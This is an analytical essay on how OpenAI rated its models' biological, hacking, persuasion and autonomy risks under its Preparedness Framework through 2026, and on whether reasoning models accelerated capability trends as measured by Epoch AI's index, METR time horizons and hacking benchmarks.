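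### Which models were Medium

The table shows every rating from GPT-4o to the end of the first framework for the models covered here.

| Model | Date of ratings | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
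| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (chat) | February 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every model in the table was Medium overall, if only because of persuasion, so the overall rating says nothing about what reasoning training changed.

The last row shows that a Medium rating in biology was not limited to reasoning models. A reasoning model received it first, but GPT-4.5, a larger chat model, received it five months later. OpenAI justified GPT-4.5's rating in the same words it had used for o1, saying that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That justification was reasonable, since GPT-4.5 scored within three points of o1 on the virology questions.

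The ratings for hacking and autonomy fit the idea better, because only reasoning models reached Medium in either. Deep research was the first to reach Medium in hacking, and it far outscored GPT-4.5 on the professional CTF challenges.

o3-mini was the first in autonomy, eight weeks after OpenAI had rated the larger o1 Low. OpenAI (2025) attributed the change to better coding and research engineering. It kept o3-mini below High because the model still did poorly on tests of the real machine learning research that self-improvement would require.

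It is less clear that o3-mini was the first model to meet the definition. A model could reach Medium just by completing well-specified coding tasks on a small practice codebase. GPT-4.5 fixed more than a third of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software, yet OpenAI rated it Low. The definition required reliability only in the other route to Medium, which involved chains of actions and acquiring resources, though OpenAI may have wanted more reliable coding than GPT-4.5 showed. On a literal reading, some chat models had probably reached Medium too.

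### Why OpenAI kept o1 below High in biology

OpenAI mainly argued that o1 could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It had made the same argument for o1-preview. OpenAI was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before it was complete. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

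A critic examined those tests the month after o1-preview came out. For a written test to show that a model can't help a novice in the laboratory, the critic argued, the test must be clearly easier than helping a novice, and the model must clearly fail it. None of the three met both conditions:

- ProtocolQA is probably easier than helping a novice, but o1-preview did not fail it. The final model slightly outscored experts who could use Google.
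- On the test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI did not publish an expert score until December, so an outsider could not tell in September whether o1-preview had failed.
- On the cloning questions, o1-preview scored well below the experts' 60%. But these questions may be harder than the real task. Experts need special software and typically 10 to 60 minutes for each one, and some biological threats involve no cloning at all.

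The critic also objected that a model working alone may do much worse than a person working with it. On long questions about biological threats in the GPT-4o trial, novices scored roughly 20% to 30% with the internet and 50% to 70% with the model's help. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on long-form questions. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, a single-answer test doesn't measure what a novice can add by asking follow-up questions, checking an answer elsewhere and breaking a problem into parts.

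The novices' results also don't fit well with GPT-4o's Low rating, which was for models about as useful as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI defined Medium by help to experts, so no rating clearly covered a model that helped novices answer written questions but did not enable them to make anything. Some of the apparent change between GPT-4o and o1-preview may therefore come from where OpenAI set the threshold for Medium.

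OpenAI described its scores as a lower bound on what its models could do, and the Safety Advisory Group weighed them alongside the judgement of experts who had questioned the models. OpenAI worded the lower-bound caveat more strongly for o3-mini than for o1, writing that better prompts, longer runs or further training were "likely to" bring out more capability, where the o1 card had said "could".

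If a model scores at least as well as an expert's assistant would, it has reached Medium, and better elicitation can't undo that. But the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it can't rule out High. OpenAI therefore stopped at Medium based on its judgement of how much ability its tests had missed and how much hands-on skill matters.

OpenAI had better evidence by December. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, o1 scored well below the median scientist. But this still compares the model with scientists, and a novice might gain a lot from a model that does worse than a scientist.

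Later evidence suggests the conclusion was probably right. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with leading models from mid-2025, all newer than o1, were no more likely than the other novices to complete the three central tasks. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so many had the basic training described in the definition of High. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but its results make it unlikely that o1 would have enabled many such people to make a biological weapon.

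The argument about hands-on skills had another weakness. If being unable to do laboratory work were enough to keep a model below High, no model that only produces text could ever be rated High. OpenAI seems to have moved away from the argument quickly. It does not appear in the biology summaries for GPT-4.5 or o3, and in the week of GPT-4.5's release OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although that model couldn't do laboratory work either.

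### Medium disappears

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced a new version of the framework that dropped the Low and Medium ratings, leaving High and Critical. The new version also replaced the four categories with three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, the category that had made GPT-4o Medium overall, was no longer included.

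OpenAI released the first models under the new rules, o3 and o4-mini, a day later. It reported only that neither model reached High in any category, so it did not have to write a separate report on their safeguards. In biology, readers could still work out the old rating, because OpenAI repeated the sentence about helping experts that had justified Medium for o1.

Progress in hacking was harder to follow because "not High" covered both o1 and o3, even though o3 had solved more than four times as many professional CTF challenges. Under the old framework, readers could at least see the cybersecurity rating move from Low to Medium between o1 and deep research.

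There was a reasonable case for the change, since medium did not trigger any specific safeguards and a policy is easier to follow if each level requires some action. But the public lost an early warning. A model could improve a great deal without its formal status changing, and only people who read the individual test results would notice.

### High and then Critical in hacking

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman announced the rating on X. The release came just over eleven months after deep research became the first model rated Medium in the category.

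In the meantime, the success rate of OpenAI's models on CTF challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months, according to TechInformed. These figures can't be compared with o3's score, because OpenAI had replaced many of the challenges in July 2025, removing trivial ones and adding newer ones.

The definition of High had also changed. It now meant removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past incidents of severe harm had required three skills, and that OpenAI used one test for each:

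- Professional CTF challenges tested whether the model could find and exploit advanced flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, tested consistency. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and counted the average success of a single attempt. The model had to probe each application remotely without seeing its code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.
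- Simulated networks tested whether the model could carry out a complete attack. OpenAI had added more of these since o3, and GPT-5.3-Codex left some unsolved.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, although OpenAI had expected a model to cross the High threshold soon. If CVE-Bench decided the rating, a difference of only about three successful attempts out of 102 between the two models was enough to change it.

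OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out High capability, though it did not conclude that the model definitely had it. It regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for that conclusion, because CTF challenges follow set paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. When deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI also counted refusals as successes, so that refusing would not make a model look less capable than it was.

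A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). High remained the top rating for only about seven months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

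OpenAI's definition of Critical had become easier to meet since 2023. The original required working exploits "across all software projects", while the newer one required them in many well-defended critical systems. Under either version, a model given only a general goal could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

At this level, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra, monitored all of its tool use, and paused any internal job that did not comply. It then released the model to the public with further protections.

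OpenAI released its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for both High and Critical in biology, for Critical in cybersecurity, and for High in self-improvement. Self-improvement therefore appears to be the only category where the main question is still whether a model reaches High. GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached that level in February.

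Anthropic similarly kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2, then applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### Were the Medium ratings right?

No evidence since 2024 has shown that o1 should have been rated High in biology, and the laboratory trial suggests that it should not have been. If the Medium rating was right, it was right only briefly. OpenAI treated a model as High in biology ten months after first rating one Medium, and in hacking after eleven months.

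Those intervals reflect a change in OpenAI's burden of proof as well as changes in capability. OpenAI kept o1 at Medium without tests that could rule out High, but later treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. By the later standard, the three tests OpenAI used for o1-preview would have been a weak basis for a rating below High. ChatGPT agent's biology scores were mostly close to o3's, so much of the apparent jump from "not High" to High came from the more cautious standard.

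The better criticism of the Medium rating is that it was too coarse. In biology it covered o1-preview, which barely beat GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, and deep research, which OpenAI considered close to being able to help novices create biological threats. It also covered GPT-4.5, which did worse than deep research on two stages of OpenAI's long-form questions. A policymaker who saw only the ratings would have seen no difference between these models in biology and no warning that the next level was only months away.

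## Whether reasoning models broke the capability trend

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly after September 2024, but they depended partly on where the company set its thresholds. Scores collected over several years are a better guide to whether progress sped up. On general tests, progress accelerated during 2024 to nearly twice its earlier rate. Reasoning training probably explains much of the change, although the best-fitting date for the acceleration is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Progress in hacking also sped up, but biology has no comparable series of scores.

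### How to test for a break in a trend

The basic test compares two ways of summarising the best scores at each date. One is a single straight line. The other is a pair of lines with different slopes that meet at some date. A computer tries thousands of possible dates and keeps the one that leaves the smallest errors. The two joined lines have this equation:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *d*)

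Here *t* is time in years and *d* is the date of the bend. The slope is *b* before the bend and *b* + *c* after it. If *c* is zero, the equation describes a single straight line.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because *c* and *d* are two extra numbers to adjust. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each adjustable number. The penalty per number is 2 in one common measure, AIC, and the natural logarithm of the number of data points in another, BIC, or about 2.8 for 17 points. They prefer the version with the lower total of misfit and penalty.

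Epoch AI tested whether two lines fit the trend better than one on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but Epoch AI fitted the lines only to the 17 that had the highest score to date when they were released. The index rose by about 8 points a year before April 8, 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Two lines fit better than one on both AIC (43.6 versus 48.8) and BIC (47.0 versus 50.4), where lower scores are better. When Epoch AI repeated the test on resampled sets of models, two lines fit better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

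This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show exactly when. Three months after the bend, the faster line is less than two points above where the slower one would have been, while the 90% range for GPT-4o's score in May 2024 is about 13 points wide. A new record also came only about every three months. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its range for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, on which progress would speed up gradually rather than on a particular date.

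### Separate lines for reasoning and chat models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied a stricter test to four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of line and curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months.

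Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On any single measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. WeirdML showed no acceleration. That may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for, or because it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

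Using index data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. It fitted these trends to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting other models. Epoch AI sorted the models by hand, so the fit assumes that the two groups differ and only measures by how much. It also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the trend line for other models stops in February 2025.

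The same data includes DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model and scored 133.1 and 139.7 respectively. The 6.6-point gap is about as much as chat models gained in a year, so on this index reasoning training produced a jump. But DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 scored 137.1, which closed 60% of the gap, much as it had on METR's tests.

### How METR measures time horizons

The points on Epoch AI's index have no meaning outside it. METR's time horizon uses a unit people can picture, the time a person needs for a task. METR calculates it in four steps:

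1. Professionals in software, machine learning or hacking attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the equation ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and a higher *β* means that its success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.5. The left side is zero there, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If *α* is 3.6 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would have a 77% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 23% chance on a 256-minute task. Its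 chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less.

A horizon of two hours refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the code would finish sooner, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever that employee does in two hours.

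The table shows horizons in minutes on METR's original tasks and on the larger set it introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Release | Type | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Chat | 5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Chat | 19 | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reasoning | 22 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Chat | 30 | – |
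| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 39 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Reasoning | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Reasoning | 289 | 320 |

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising the tasks, METR (2026) found almost the same figure, 196 days, but much faster growth in recent years. The doubling time was 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for those from 2024 onwards. The horizon grows about 3.6 times in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17 times if it doubles every 89 days.

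These periods overlap, so they don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. Epoch AI found that progress in METR's original series sped up by about 40% from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring very large jumps in 2025, but had seen none.

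Time horizons kept growing in 2026. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks.

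The choice of tasks strongly affects these figures. The January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest.

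METR (2026) reported in March that the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Critics have also pointed out that the original set had few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, because these made up most of the few tasks that take people two to four hours.

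At least for a given set of tasks, errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A consistent error could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Time horizons are also hard to interpret in the range that models crossed in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measured in minutes, the rise from GPT-4 to the October 2024 Claude looks more impressive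 than it was. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, the results followed METR's plot almost exactly, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

### Did progress speed up before o1-preview?

The main objection to crediting reasoning models with the speed-up is that it began before they existed. Epoch AI's best estimate is that its index began rising faster five months before o1-preview, and even the latest date in its range, August 19, 2024, is more than three weeks before that model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both chat models, set records on the faster trend.

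Chat models' scores support this objection. In the 13 months from the original GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by only 1.4 points. Over the next five and a half months, chat models raised it by another 5 points. The last of these models, a new version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out 12 days after o1-preview, too soon for o1-preview to have influenced it.

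METR's figures show a similar pattern. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about twice GPT-4o's horizon of 9 minutes. The October version, also a chat model, reached 30 minutes and beat o1-preview, even though, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, METR had slightly modified its scaffold for o1-preview. The October 2024 bend in METR's series fits the arrival of reasoning models well, but the best model on METR's tasks that month was not a reasoning model.

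However, the early date in the index could come from the method. Two joined lines can't show a sudden jump, so if scores jump, the best fit starts climbing before the jump to reach the new level. Epoch AI's separate lines show how large this effect could be. On the day of o1-preview's release, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for chat models and rising 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, so a joined fit could place the bend in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September. Resampling doesn't remove the problem, because every resample is also fitted with joined lines.

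The slow year before April 2024 may also be misleading. GPT-4 scored about three points above the chat line when it came out, and it took the industry almost a year to beat it. Some of the rapid progress that followed may have been other developers catching up with GPT-4 and passing it.

Most likely, chat models were already improving somewhat faster by mid-2024, and reasoning models then added a jump in capability and a faster rate of improvement. With so few record-setting models, the data can't show how much each contributed.

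### Other explanations

Higher spending on training could instead explain the bend in the trend, but only if spending growth sped up, because developers were already spending more every year and steady growth would produce a steady line. At OpenAI, pretraining loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to o3, which is evidence against both higher pretraining spending and better pretraining data as explanations, at least for code.

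Part of the faster trend comes from test-time compute, the computation a model uses for each answer, because Epoch AI's index uses results for o1, o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. A user who chose low effort would have seen less of the acceleration.

Developers could also have used reinforcement learning on code before o1, in models that did not write long chains of thought. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software, and why its score rose between June and October 2024 with almost no change in loss. The disagreement over dates would also matter less, because reinforcement learning would be the main cause either way, and o1 would mark when OpenAI combined it with long reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division between reasoning and other models isn't clean, because heavier reinforcement learning,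 more computing per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months.

The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* also credited the combination of reasoning training and extra computing at the time of use, and the trend data can't separate their effects.

The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the change. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning best, and developers have deliberately tried to improve models' performance on them. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

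METR's November 2026 update supports the warning. It included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results compare performance at only one date, though, and models could be improving quickly on judgement from a lower start.

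### Hacking

Hacking has followed the general trend, as one would expect, since computers can easily check the results. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's method to offensive hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder reports that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The 9.8-month figure includes the faster recent years, so the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer.

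In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. UK AISI gives no separate rate for the years before reasoning models, so the two estimates can't be read as a before-and-after comparison. The later estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for o1-preview and later models, so models' hacking and general software abilities have been advancing at about the same pace.

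Other figures in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* go back further. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DIGIT. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, meaning one that might take a person ten years of experience to do, according to Computer Weekly. The rise is large, but we can't tell from two dates when it was fastest.

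The evidence for a sudden jump with the first reasoning models is weaker. o1 solved only four more Cybench challenges than the best chat model. OpenAI's professional CTF scores rose much more between o1 and o3. AISI described Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, as "some of the largest jumps" it had seen since testing began, and both were well above its 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single departure, partly because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

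Models now perform much better at hacking when given more inference compute. But this change also appeared roughly a year after o1, as larger token limits had done little for earlier models.

### Autonomy and AI research

On METR's tasks, o1 raised the record time horizon from 30 minutes to 39, a smaller step than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made. DeepSeek R1's lead over V3 was also small. Capability did not clearly jump when reasoning models arrived, but it did start rising faster. Larger budgets also helped less than they did in hacking.

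A second acceleration, with a different cause, may have begun in late 2025. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thought AI automation of research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times, measured against March 2024 to October 2025.

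Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Public scores offer a partial check. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast and within METR's range. But some of that gain came from catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 had been three points behind GPT-5. The highest score from any company stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. By September 1, no other model had beaten Fable 5.

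If AI is now speeding up its own development, the steeper trend since 2024 does not measure the effect of reasoning training alone. Reasoning models may still be an indirect cause of the speedup, because they do the automated research.

### Biology

The first reasoning models did noticeably better than GPT-4o at virology and written biology advice. But GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well at virology without reasoning training, so the virology gain did not require it.

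UK AISI's trends report is more positive about how much models help with laboratory work than Active Site's trial with novices, which found no significant benefit on its central tasks. According to DIGIT, the report found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since people with models did seem to do better at growing cells in the trial. The results may differ because the researchers chose different tasks, and neither shows how fast models are improving.

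It is unknown whether models' progress in biology sped up. Developers and testers have changed the questions, marking and human baselines too often to combine the results into a single trend. WMDP was too easy by the time reasoning models arrived, and harder tests such as World-Class Biology have no long run of scores from chat models. The general capability trend is a poor substitute because it comes largely from mathematics and programming, and a computer can't check a laboratory procedure the way it can check a program.

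There is little sign that extra thinking helps much here. Web access and tools have helped more, at least on questions that depend on published work.

Someone could still build the missing series by giving old and new models the same unpublished questions, with the same tools and several thinking budgets, but this gets harder with time. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.
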